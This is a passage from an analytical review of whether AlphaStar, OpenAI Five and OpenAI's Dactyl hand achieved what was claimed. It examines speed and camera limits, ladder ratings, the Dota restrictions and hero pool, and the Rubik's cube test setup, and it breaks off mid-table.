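The camera restricted AlphaStar less than a real screen restricts a person. It hid some information about enemy units, but the agent could still see and select its own units anywhere on the map. Human players can select distant units with a key, but only after assigning them to numbered control groups. Liu calls AlphaStar's camera a "fake camera" for this reason. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, but his paper describes a looser rule. The agent needed the camera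 to attack a particular unit or place a building, but it could send its army to any point on the map, and more accurately than a person could by clicking on the small overview map.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge these differences and argue that AlphaStar hardly exploited them, because it had learned its habits from human games. Their evidence is TLO's opinion. Korzekwa found that AlphaStar used no control groups in replays from the ladder, which he had never heard of in high-level play. This suggests that it did rely on being able to select units directly, but it doesn't mean that AlphaStar regularly did things that a person with good control groups couldn't do.

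AlphaStar's accuracy gave it a clearer advantage. It never selected the wrong unit by accident, and it lost no time moving a mouse between units, though Vinyals estimated that it could pick a location to within about half the width of a medium-sized unit, which is not superhuman. Liu describes a game in which a group of Zerglings, fast Zerg attackers, reached AlphaStar's workers. A sensible human player would have had all the workers run away. AlphaStar made them fight and pulled back each injured worker while the others continued, even though the two sides' units overlapped on the screen. It lost no workers. Liu thinks many of AlphaStar's more aggressive decisions made sense only because it could count on this kind of control.

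### The blind test

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against European players who had agreed to possibly face it, as most had. Battle.net chose the opponents, and AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts so that people would play normally and not look for a computer's weaknesses. Before the results came out, Korzekwa noted that anonymity gave DeepMind a reason to set realistic speed limits, because playing as it did in the December matches would have revealed that AlphaStar was a computer.

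The disguise did not fully work. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they also saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. DeepMind stopped testing the version on those accounts, which had trained for 27 days and ranked in the top 0.5%, while its rating was still rising. It then spread the final version's games over several accounts.

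The final version consisted of three agents, one for each race, and each played 30 games.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | MMR | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

About 90,000 Europeans had played enough to be ranked, so roughly 60 of them ranked above the Protoss agent and a little over 200 above the Zerg agent. The Terran and Zerg agents won equally often but have different ratings because their opponents differed in strength.

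Vinyals and colleagues calculated the ratings with Blizzard's own model. In that model, a player's chance of winning is about Φ((r − s)/568), where r is the player's rating, s is the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 568 points gives an 84% chance of winning. An agent's rating is the value of r that makes its wins and losses most likely. For an agent that wins 18 of 30 games, the standard error is about 130 points, so the gap between Terran and Zerg could easily be luck. The finding that all three agents were far above ordinary players is much more reliable.

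To check the method, the team applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got a rating of 6,334, compared with the 6,336 that Battle.net reported. TLO was therefore rated higher than all three agents. By the same formula, the Protoss agent would have had about a 46% chance of beating him in a single game, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%. These estimates presumably apply to TLO playing his usual race, whereas he played Protoss when he lost 5–0 in December. Korzekwa had already guessed from early replays that AlphaStar would not be the favourite in a rematch.

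These ratings are also hard to reconcile with DeepMind's conclusion in January. The camera agent had supposedly passed 7,000 MMR after seven days, but the best of the October agents reached only 6,275 after 44 days. The internal leaderboard may have overstated how well AlphaStar would do against people, or the tighter caps may have lowered its rating by hundreds of points, which would mean that speed had mattered a great deal. The October agents also had a harder task, since they had to face three races on several maps, which may explain some of the difference. But the ladder results don't support the claim that AlphaStar's decisions alone would have beaten MaNa 5–0.

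The results support the claim in the title of the *Nature* paper. AlphaStar played at Grandmaster level with each race, under limits much closer to a person's, and won 61 of its 90 games against strong opponents. Scientific American reported that it could not beat the world's best player, although programs had done so in chess and Go, but that DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called AlphaStar the strongest program for any StarCraft game but said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". The test did not measure how an agent would do against a person who could play it repeatedly.

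### Was it still faster than its opponents?

Vinyals and colleagues compared AlphaStar's effective actions per minute (EPM) with those of human players.

| Race | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
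| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar was between 3 and 13% faster on average than the human players, but its highest speeds were well below theirs. In December, its average speed had been lower than the professionals', but its bursts of useful actions had been faster.

However, the human maximums overstate how fast people can fight. Nobody gives 4,166 separately aimed orders in a minute. Much of that number probably comes from Zerg players holding down a key to produce units, even though EPM is supposed to remove pointless repeats. A cap below those maximums could still have been too high in battle, which was the mistake in the first set of limits.

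Korzekwa's early look at the ladder games gives a better comparison, because he had already studied human players in combat. In the replays he examined, AlphaStar peaked at no more than 380 APM, and the peaks came outside combat. He estimated that humans can reach at most 400 to 450 APM in combat. He had not analysed these games as thoroughly as the December ones, and he relied on players who claimed to have recognised AlphaStar. Even so, the drop from December's bursts of more than 500 APM is large.

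Liu still thinks the comparison favoured AlphaStar. In replays of the final version's Protoss games, he found that it averaged 182 EPM against its opponents' 154, although its APM was lower, at 200 against 247. At one point in a game, the human's APM was 461 and AlphaStar's was 221, but the human's EPM was only 48, while AlphaStar's was still 221. So AlphaStar did more useful work with fewer actions, and a limit on raw APM would have hidden this.

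Liu then calculates that AlphaStar gave 58% more orders than its opponents, not counting camera movements. He gets this figure by reducing each side's EPM by the share of its actions that were camera movements, which was half for the humans and about a third for AlphaStar. This looks wrong, because the game's APM counter already ignores camera movements, according to DeepMind's footnote. If the EPM counter does too, Liu has subtracted movements that were never counted, and AlphaStar's lead in the Protoss games was about 18%.

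### What happened when DeepMind changed the limits

The *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues also includes an ablation, a kind of experiment that was missing in January. An ablation changes or removes one part of a system to see how much it mattered. DeepMind trained separate agents under different limits on their actions, had them play a fixed set of test agents, and reported the results as Elo ratings.

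| Limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Actions allowed in five seconds | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | Any number | 1,392 |

The scale starts at zero for a player that never does anything, and the strongest ordinary computer opponent included with the game scores 603. DeepMind had rated that opponent at about the level of a human in the Gold league, in the middle of the ladder. An agent that could act only about once every two seconds scored 1,145, so it must have won by choosing its few actions well rather than by clicking fast.

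Halving AlphaStar's speed limit lowered its score by a negligible four points. More surprisingly, raising the limit made the agents worse. The agent with no limit scored 148 points lower than the one with the normal limit and would lose to it roughly six times out of ten. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents that can act very fast may spend their training perfecting their control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies.

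This is good evidence that AlphaStar didn't need superhuman speed to become strong, but it doesn't rule out that the December agents won through speed. The 200% limit, at 44 actions in five seconds, is the closest to the old cap of 50, and agents trained under it were weaker against other agents, many of which could also control their units very well. The same habits might work better against a person, who can't match that control. A high cap may lead agents to neglect strategy and refine their unit control instead, which is very close to what the critics thought had happened.

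Only a rematch with MaNa under the tighter cap could have settled that directly. The ablation also used a simplified setup, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiter agents. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, a little over two days at the training speed given in the paper. With more time, the faster agents might have caught up.

Another result in the paper bears on Pietikäinen's theory that spam clicking had forced DeepMind to set high caps. DeepMind had the agent that learned only by imitation play against itself under various limits, and the limit of 22 actions did not reduce its chance of winning. If imitated spam had been using up its allowance, a cap that low should have hurt it. However, the new limit ignored duplicate actions, so an agent could repeat an order without the repeats counting. The result could therefore mean either that DeepMind had solved the problem Pietikäinen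 described or that the problem was never large.

In a simpler test of the camera, DeepMind had agents trained only by imitation play the game's strongest ordinary computer opponent. They won 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one, so the camera roughly tripled their losses. This is only weak evidence of how a camera would have affected the December agents, which had practised for a long time after the imitation stage and faced far better players. The January leaderboard suggests that reinforcement learning can overcome most of the handicap, at least against other agents.

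### What the professionals thought

TLO called the new conditions "very fair" in a statement included in the *Nature* paper. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but no longer felt beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and that it controlled some things better than people and others worse. He also noticed that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once, which he attributed to the camera.

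He had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-written the paper, so he was not an independent judge of them. But he had lost to the earlier version and knew better than almost anyone how the two compared. MaNa, who was not an author, also welcomed the restrictions in a comment that DeepMind published, although he said that as a professional he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. A third professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, said AlphaStar had the speed of the best players and a style entirely its own.

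TLO's comments on the old version are more revealing because they were unflattering to DeepMind. "The playstyle before the limitations was a little bit degenerate," he told Rock Paper Shotgun. AlphaStar had often favoured a single type of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. Very soon after DeepMind tightened the limits, he saw it use more varied strategies. Vinyals agreed that AlphaStar had developed its skills because of the restrictions. Their account fits the ablation and the Stalker battle, but it is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's earlier statement that click rate did not explain the wins.

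Liu thought AlphaStar's final version still played each race repetitively, despite the improvement in variety. He found that in 93% of its Zerg games, it built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers, which are long-range units. He and TLO may both be right, because TLO was comparing AlphaStar with its earlier self, while Liu was comparing it with human professionals.

### The games against Serral, and later agents

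AlphaStar appeared in public again on 1 and 2 November 2019 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention in California. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* describes the computers Blizzard set up for visitors to play against it. One of its opponents was apparently Serral, then among the best players in the world.

The evidence about AlphaStar's match against Serral is thin. In a TL.net forum thread (franzji and others, 2019), one user wrote that AlphaStar had won 4–1 and linked to two Twitter posts by TLO. Another replied that Serral had not been able to use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys. Users also disagreed about which races the two sides had played. If the score is right, the match may be the closest AlphaStar came to beating one of the best players under something like human limits. But professionals depend on years of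 practice with a particular keyboard layout, and playing without it is a serious handicap, so five games under those conditions can't outweigh the ladder ratings.

Other groups continued after DeepMind stopped. SCC, a system that learned in a similar way, beat professional players in June 2020. It used the raw interface, and Liu concluded from videos of its games that it had no camera. By converting its APM with a ratio taken from AlphaStar's games, he estimated its speed at about 295 EPM, compared with 182 for AlphaStar's Protoss agent. SCC's wins are therefore open to the same objections as those of December 2018. TStarBot-X, whose developers released its code, included some hand-written rules and was weaker than SCC. When Liu revised his review in September 2021, neither system had beaten top professionals with a camera and speed limits as strict as AlphaStar's on the ladder.

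## How much of Dota 2 did OpenAI Five play?

Unlike the October 2019 version of AlphaStar, OpenAI Five never played Dota 2 under the game's normal rules. OpenAI lifted most of the restrictions before the April 2019 match against OG, the world champions, but kept the limit on heroes.

| | June 2018 | Benchmark, 5 August 2018 | The International, 22–23 August 2018 | OG, 13 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
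| Heroes available | 5, the same for both teams | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Who chose the line-ups | Fixed in advance | The teams, except in game 3 | A third party | The teams |
| Couriers per team | Several | 5, invulnerable | 1, mortal | 1, mortal |
| Wards and Roshan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summons and illusions | No | No | No | No |
| Opponents | Amateurs and semi-professionals | Mostly current or former professionals | Professionals | World champions |
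| Result | Won most games | Won 2–1 | Lost both games | Won 2–0 |

In June 2018 both teams had to use the same five heroes, which The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* lists as Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. Players also could not use wards, which they place on the map to see what is happening nearby, or fight Roshan, a monster that gives large bonuses to the team that kills him. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* explains that a team needs to know when its opponents are attacking Roshan, and that wards help it find out. A game without either demands much less skill at finding and using hidden information.

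OpenAI admitted at the time that wards and Roshan were central to professional play. It also said that the hero restriction made the game "very different" from Dota at the highest level, though less different from ordinary public matches. By July it had added wards, Roshan and invisibility, and enlarged the pool to 18 heroes. OpenAI noted that many commenters had expected these improvements to take another year.

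Berner and colleagues kept one restriction besides the hero pool to the end. They left out the items and bonuses that let a player briefly control several units, either summoned creatures or illusory copies of a hero. OpenAI Five used one copy of its network for each hero, and the team wanted to avoid the technical work of making it control more than one unit.

### Why the couriers mattered

A courier carries items from the shop to a hero elsewhere on the map. In a normal game, the whole team shares one, and the enemy can kill it. A hero who loses a lot of health in an attack usually has to retreat and recover, so the defenders benefit from any damage they do.

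At the Benchmark, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. A hero low on health could spend some gold on healing items, have the courier bring them to the front, and keep fighting when it would normally have had to retreat. This favoured a team that attacked all the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that the extra couriers had led its program to develop a "signature high-pressure playstyle". OpenAI forbade both teams to use the couriers as scouts or shields, but the couriers could still deliver healing items.

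The human team also had five couriers, but its members had learned the game with one, while OpenAI Five had been practising with several. OpenAI Five's two wins each took less than 25 minutes, compared with about 45 for an evenly matched game.

The extra couriers may explain how OpenAI Five came to play in this fast style, but it could win quickly without them. Playing later with just one courier, it beat the professional team Alliance in 17 minutes and won its second game against OG in 21.

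### The defeats at The International

OpenAI changed to a single courier on 18 August 2018, four days before OpenAI Five's first match at The International. The program then lost to paiN Gaming in 52 minutes and to a team of Chinese stars in 46. The timing suggested that OpenAI Five could win only with the extra couriers, but OpenAI disagreed. It thought the program needed more training and bug fixes, and was limited by its remaining hand-written parts. It also said that OpenAI Five had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

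Two games cannot separate the effect of the couriers from the effects of the other changes since the Benchmark. The opponents were much better. The paiN players had won an average of $350,000 each in tournaments, and the Chinese players about $1 million each. A third party had chosen the heroes, so OpenAI Five could not draft its own team. Valve had also just released a new version of the game.

Berner and colleagues report two other changes that weaken the comparison further. On the day OpenAI changed the courier rule, it also removed what they call "cheating" observations from the program's input. They do not explain what these were, but the name suggests that the Benchmark version had received information that people could not see. In the last days before the tournament, the researchers also kept changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each round of training alters the network,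 in the hope of a sudden improvement. They later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

The private matches are more informative because they show that OpenAI Five was already losing to strong professionals before the courier rule changed. On 9 August, four days after the Benchmark, it played three games against Team Secret, a professional team. It still had multiple couriers, and the teams drafted their heroes. It won the first game in 17 minutes but lost the next two.

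Between October 2018 and February 2019, under the single-courier rule, OpenAI Five won all ten listed games against three professional teams, Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance. In three of these games, the teams used line-ups from The International, and in two others both sides had the same heroes. OpenAI Five could therefore beat professionals with one courier and without drafting its own heroes. It had lost to different teams in August, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results fit OpenAI's explanation that the system needed more training.

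By April, OpenAI Five had used eight times as much training computation as it had by The International in August. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version. OpenAI cautions that the newer version had an advantage, because the games used the current rules and the older version had trained on earlier ones.

### How OpenAI Five chose its heroes

At the Benchmark, OpenAI Five also drafted its own heroes for the first time. Its network already estimated its probability of winning from the current state of the game. According to the results post by OpenAI (2018), the team used this estimate to build a drafting program in a week. For each of the 11 million ways of forming two teams from 18 heroes, they created an artificial starting state and recorded the network's estimate. The program then searched the possible sequences of picks and, at each turn, chose the hero that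 would give it the best chance of winning if the opponents made their best replies.

After the first draft, the network estimated OpenAI Five's chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. After the second draft, its estimate was 76.2%. OpenAI Five won both games.

For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately gave it a bad combination. The program's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% at the start and rose to 17% at one point, but the human team won after 36 minutes.

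This loss doesn't prove that OpenAI Five played badly in an unfamiliar situation, because a human team would also struggle with heroes that its opponents' supporters had picked to make it lose. The network had learned to estimate its chances from games between copies of itself, so an estimate of 2.9% means that even an equally good opponent would be expected to beat it almost every time from that position.

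The estimates are more informative about the first two games. If the 95% estimate was accurate, OpenAI Five was already very likely to win game 1 when play began. Drafting is part of Dota, so this was a legitimate advantage, but the program got it by evaluating every possible pairing, which is feasible only with a very small hero pool. Players came to respect its drafts, and in the public games of April 2019 people often quit as soon as they saw that the draft had gone against them.

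### The match against OG

Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* reports that the match used the latest version of the game and Captain's Draft, a mode in which the captains pick from a limited set of heroes. In this match, the set was the 17 heroes that OpenAI Five could play.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG drafted its first line-up to exploit two supposed weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a vulnerability to early ambushes and an inability to deal with randomness. Its picks included Riki, a hero that Berner and colleagues say people play very differently from OpenAI Five.

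OG's first pick raised OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%, and OG's next two picks raised it further. OG's last two picks, including Riki, were the best available according to the program's estimates. About five minutes into the game, OG killed several of OpenAI Five's heroes and the estimate fell. At around 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row and its estimate reached 95%. It won after 38 minutes, and the second game was much shorter.

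OG had won the world championship in August 2018 but was no longer clearly the best team. Irpan found one ranking that had it 11th at the time of the match. He didn't think this mattered, because OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams and could probably beat the top ones with more training. He had expected OG to have a chance only if the restrictions were radically different from those at The International, and they were not.

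This match was much closer to normal Dota than the Benchmark was. OpenAI Five had one mortal courier like everybody else, and it faced OG, whose players knew the game as well as anyone. But they could not use 100 of the 117 heroes, or anything they had learned about those heroes.

### How much harder is a larger hero pool?

With n heroes available, the number of ways to give five to one team and five others to the opposing team is

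C(n, 5) × C(n − 5, 5),

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from n. For 17 heroes, this is 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896, the figure that Berner and colleagues give. (Irpan gives twice as many, but the formula already counts separately the cases in which the two teams swap heroes.) For 117 heroes, it is 167,549,733 × 134,153,712, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁶. The full game therefore has about 4.6 billion times as many pairings of teams.

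This ratio matters for OpenAI's drafting method. A computer that evaluated a million pairings a second would finish the 17-hero list in five seconds, but the full list would take about 700 years. Irpan points out that a full pool would therefore have required a program that learned which heroes to draft. He thought this was feasible but a further obstacle.

The ratio is a very bad measure of how much harder the game is to play, because skills carry over from one pairing to another. A player who knows how to retreat, how to attack a tower or how to use a particular hero's abilities can apply that knowledge in pairings never seen before, and people learn Dota this way. If an agent had to learn each pairing separately, the full game would be hopeless. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice come to roughly 500 million games if each lasted 45 minutes. That is enough to play every pairing of 17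 heroes about 100 times, but only about one in every 40 million pairings of 117 heroes.

Berner and colleagues trained agents from scratch with hero pools of different sizes and compared how quickly they improved. An agent with 80 heroes learned at about 0.8 times the speed of one with 17. Eighty heroes allow about 85 million times as many match-ups between two teams of five as 17 do. If the difficulty had grown anywhere near as fast as the number of match-ups, the agent with 80 would have learned almost nothing.

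The researchers tested every agent with the same five heroes, which all the pools included, to make the comparison fair. The agent with 80 heroes had practised each of these five about a fifth as often as the agent with 17, but took only slightly longer to reach the same level. Most of what it learned with the other heroes must also have been useful with these five.

However, the experiment tested the agent with five heroes, so it did not measure how well the agent played the other 75. It also covered only the very early stages of training, when an agent has to learn things that help with any hero, such as not walking into enemy towers. Against professionals, the peculiarities of each hero matter much more, and the slowdown might be much larger.

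After The International, OpenAI made its one full-scale attempt to enlarge the pool, spending several weeks training OpenAI Five with up to 25 heroes. OpenAI reports that play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of Dota players and was still improving, but not fast enough to reach a professional level before the match against OG. It did not have time to find out why, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the training games might need better matchmaking, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up with those the program had already mastered. OpenAI went back to the old pool and then dropped Lich, whose abilities Valve had changed significantly. That left 17 heroes.

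These results are consistent, because adding heroes to an expert agent is a different task from starting with all of them. Berner and colleagues predict that an agent trained on the larger pool from the start would become about as strong as OpenAI Five with roughly 20% more training. (At 0.8 times the speed, it would need 25% more.) They had enough computation to test this. After the OG match, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. It needed about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and beat it in over 98% of games. Training with the larger pool, even at 25% more computation than Rerun, would still have taken far less than OpenAI Five did. But they report no such run, so their prediction is based on the early stages of learning, and the only attempt to reach professional level with more heroes failed in the time available.

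### What people supplied

OpenAI Five also had help that did not depend on the rules of the match. Some of it resembled AlphaStar's advantages.

At each step, the program received about 16,000 numbers all at once, including the position and health of every visible unit, rather than an image of the screen. A person has to move the view around the map and click on heroes to see what they are carrying. According to The Register, the numbers also let the program calculate exactly how far its attacks would reach. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told The Register that getting the information all at once mattered little, since players can scroll around the map, glance at a small overview and jump between units with keys. The program did not see enemies hidden from its team, and it lacked a few things that people can see. At first, for instance, its data did not show the areas where one of Sniper's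 attacks was landing, so it learned to walk out of them when its health fell but not to avoid walking in.

Berner and colleagues do not believe that the data feed gave the program a significant advantage over people. They are probably right that the feed mattered less than AlphaStar's view of the whole map, because a Dota player controls one hero, not an army spread over several places. But unlike DeepMind with AlphaStar, they report no experiment with a camera.

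The feed may have helped with teamwork. A copy of the same network controlled each of the five heroes, and each copy received almost the same information about the whole team. The copies had no special channel for sending messages, but they hardly needed one. A human player has to tell teammates what is happening elsewhere or hope they have noticed.

OpenAI Five's reaction time was unfair at first, averaging about 80 milliseconds in June 2018. Brockman explained that the program looked at every fourth frame of the game, so it saw an event 1.5 frames late on average and could act one frame after that, for a total of 82.5 milliseconds at 33 milliseconds a frame. OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds before the Benchmark. The final program took five to eight frames to react, or 217 milliseconds on average. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something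 they see, and Berner and colleagues expect them to be slower in a real game.

OpenAI noticed no change in the program's play when it first slowed the reactions down, and it attributed the program's strength more to teamwork than to reflexes, but it gave no figures. Some people at the Benchmark still thought they could not match the program's execution. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* includes the opinion that nobody could beat it "mechanically" and that people would have to surprise it. By the OG match, Irpan thought the program played like someone with very good mechanics and no longer seemed superhuman. Its reaction time was still the same however much was happening, whereas a person may be distracted or looking at the wrong part of the map.

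Hand-written rules, rather than the network, set the order in which each hero improved its abilities and bought items, chose which items it kept ready for use, and moved the courier. Until December 2018, they also decided when a dead hero should pay gold to return to the game at once (a "buyback"). These choices are partly strategic. For example, a human player can buy an item to counter a particular enemy, whereas OpenAI Five followed a fixed list for each hero.

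The rules gave the program knowledge it had not learned, but also made it inflexible. Berner and colleagues think the program would have become stronger without the rules, but they kept them because it was already winning. Handing a decision over to the network was also risky. When OpenAI first let the network control buyback, it did so badly, and the agents began to adapt their whole strategy to games in which everybody misused buyback. OpenAI had to introduce the change gradually, in a growing share of the training games.

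The rewards for gold, towers and other intermediate goals were a different kind of help, because they affected only training. The researchers wrote them from their own knowledge of Dota, and they also intervened when the agents missed something that human players know to be useful. Early agents lost every fight with Roshan and so learned to stay away from him for good. The researchers then gave him a random amount of health in each training game, so that he was sometimes easy to kill. When the agents got into the habit of moving around as a group of five, the researchers assigned heroes to particular parts of the map and penalised them for leaving. (A later experiment suggested that this had not been necessary.)

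To see how much the intermediate rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues trained an agent that received a reward only for winning. They rated it on a scale where a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. It reached 155, compared with 100 or so for a program written entirely by hand and 254 for the version that beat OG. It had learned to coordinate fights late in the game but was weaker at the beginning. The experiment was small, so we don't know how good such an agent would have become with OpenAI Five's resources. But the agent evidently learned to play reasonably well without people telling it what was worth doing at every stage.

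### What the missing heroes cost

Players had complained that the courier rule meant they were not watching real Dota, so OpenAI changed it. Irpan's objection to the hero pool was harder to address. He was impressed by the win over OG, but he had hoped the program would find strategies that professionals had overlooked, as programs had done in Go. A program trained without most of the heroes may learn strategies that work only when those heroes are absent, so it can teach people less about the full game.

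Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five rated Sniper highly, as human players do within the same pool of 17 heroes, but gave Earthshaker a lower value than people would. A hero who is strong in that pool may be weak when opponents can choose a counter from another 100. Earthshaker's rating was also low partly because the program handled the geometry of one of his abilities poorly. Irpan was similarly unsure whether the program's habit of using buyback early in the game was a good idea that professionals had missed or just a quirk.

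Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out in January 2019 that AlphaStar had played the same game anybody could buy, while OpenAI Five had lost at a "cutback version" of Dota. DeepMind's announcement that month made a similar contrast, mostly with earlier StarCraft programs. It said the best of them had needed aids such as hand-written parts, restricted rules or simplified maps, whereas AlphaStar played "the full game".

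In January, this contrast favoured AlphaStar less than it sounded, because its agents still played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. OpenAI Five's 17 heroes were also a small part of Dota 2, but they produced millions of different match-ups. By October, AlphaStar played all three races and had a much better claim to be playing the full game. In its post that month, DeepMind also credited OpenAI Five with demonstrating the power of self-play.

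AlphaStar also had no hand-written rules like the ones OpenAI Five used to buy items. It learned the comparable decisions about what to build, but Berner and colleagues observe that statistics from human games guided those decisions during training.

OpenAI answered complaints about the restrictions by saying that they were unfinished work and that it was removing them as training went on. In July 2018 it described them as the last parts of the game it had not yet integrated. Its engineers had developed methods, which they called "surgery", for adding new inputs, actions and rules to a trained network without losing its skill, and they used these methods more than twenty times in ten months. OpenAI Five moved to a new version of Dota eight days before it played OG.

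This record supports OpenAI for most of the restrictions. The program coped with wards, Roshan, invisibility and a single courier, and went on to beat better teams than before. It also did not need to meet the harder rules gradually, since Rerun learned under the final rules from the start and became the stronger player. One item, the Divine Rapier, did cause trouble. It is a powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. Rerun got worse when it began using the weapon and improved again when the researchers repeated the experiment without it.

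The answer doesn't work for the hero pool. OpenAI expanded the pool from five heroes to 18 in the summer of 2018, but the pool had 17 when OpenAI retired the program in April 2019.

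## Did the robot hand solve the Rubik's cube?

Dactyl physically solved some scrambled cubes, and OpenAI released uncut video of this. But its neural networks did not choose which faces to turn, and in OpenAI's tests the hand usually failed to solve a fully scrambled cube. Whether the headline was justified depends on which part of the task was difficult and how reliably the hand could do it.

### From a scrambled cube to finger movements

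The Kociemba solver, which involves no learning, takes the cube's current arrangement and returns a list of face turns that will solve it. The hand turned only the top face, because the researchers found this far easier than turning the others. To turn the left face by 180 degrees, for example, the hand flipped the cube once to bring that face to the top and then made two quarter turns.

Akkaya and colleagues used a neural network, called the control policy, to choose the finger movements 12.5 times a second. Each time, the policy received the positions of the fingertips, the position and orientation of the cube, the angles of its six faces and the next goal. It then picked one of 11 adjustments for each of the hand's 20 powered joints. It also had a memory of what had happened so far. The hand sometimes turned the wrong face by accident, but the best policies could usually turn it back and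 then make the right turn without a new instruction.

The policy needed accurate information about the cube because a slightly misaligned face can jam the faces next to it. A motion-capture system tracked lights on the fingertips, and a second neural network used images from three cameras to estimate the cube's position and orientation. The angles of the faces were harder to see because the fingers and palm hid much of the cube.

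In the main setup, sensors inside the cube measured those angles. The researchers started with a Giiker cube, a commercial product with built-in sensors and a Bluetooth connection. Its sensors could register only full quarter turns, so the team replaced them with ones accurate to about 5 degrees. In another setup, the vision network also had to estimate the angles from camera images. The team used a regular cube for this and cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the network could detect how far a face had turned.

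### A simulator that gets harder

The researchers trained the control policy entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, using the same training code as OpenAI Five. They had decided by hand how much to vary the simulator for the block in 2018, but for the cube they used a procedure called automatic domain randomization (ADR) to set this.

ADR gives each property of the simulated world, such as the size of the cube, a lower and an upper limit. Both limits start at the same value, so the policy first practises in a single world. Later, in about half of the simulated runs, ADR sets one property to one of its limits and picks the others at random from within their ranges. Once it has 240 results for a limit, it averages the number of steps the policy completed. If the average is at least 20, ADR moves the limit outwards and the training gets harder. If the average is 10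 or lower, it moves the limit back in. (Irpan wrote that the ranges never narrow, but the published algorithm does narrow them.)

By the end of training, the simulated cube could be 49 to 66 millimetres wide and weigh 36 to 158 grams. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. The simulator also disturbed the hand and cube using the outputs of random, untrained networks. This worked better than training a network to make the policy fail, perhaps because the random networks produced more varied disturbances.

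The researchers measured how varied the simulated worlds were with

H = (1/d) × Σ log(highᵢ − lowᵢ),

where d is the number of properties and highᵢ − lowᵢ is the width of the range for property i. H is the average logarithm of the widths, so it rises by 0.69 when every range doubles. It was 0.479 for the best cube policy and at most −0.569 for the ranges chosen by hand. The automatic ranges were therefore typically at least 2.8 times as wide.

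The clearest evidence for ADR comes from the block. With equal training time and computing power, a policy trained with ADR reached an average of 13.3 targets in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for one trained with the hand-chosen ranges. On the cube, the averages were only 3.8 and 1.8 steps, and neither policy got through even half of a scramble. Getting that far with ADR took months of training on a larger scale, while the researchers kept improving the simulator and the network.

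Irpan, who works on robot learning, thought much of the progress came from building a better simulator. The team had added tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand and adjusted it to match recordings of the real one. On a simplified cube with only two turning faces, these changes raised the average from 4.8 rotations to 14.3. In the blog post, Akkaya and colleagues claim that ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world". The claim is roughly true of the cube, which they calibrated only crudely, but not of the hand.

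### Ten attempts at one scramble

OpenAI reported that Dactyl succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles needing 15 rotations and 20% of the time on scrambles needing 26. Both numbers come from the same ten attempts.

To save labour and avoid mistakes in setting up the cube, the researchers started each attempt with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it. Every attempt used the same scramble, which they had generated at random with the World Cube Association's software. It required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 steps. An attempt ended if the hand dropped the cube or failed to complete a step within 128 seconds. If the hand finished the scramble, it began to undo it, and the researchers stopped the attempt after 50 steps.

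Scrambling is a fair substitute for solving here, because a quarter turn is equally hard for the fingers however the colours are arranged. But it means the Kociemba solver played no part in the measured results, which test only manipulation.

The researchers counted 43 steps as a full solve and 22 as half of one. The first 22 steps contained 15 quarter turns, which is the source of the "15 rotations" figure.

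| Policy | Source of face angles | Average steps | Reached 22 steps | Reached 43 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
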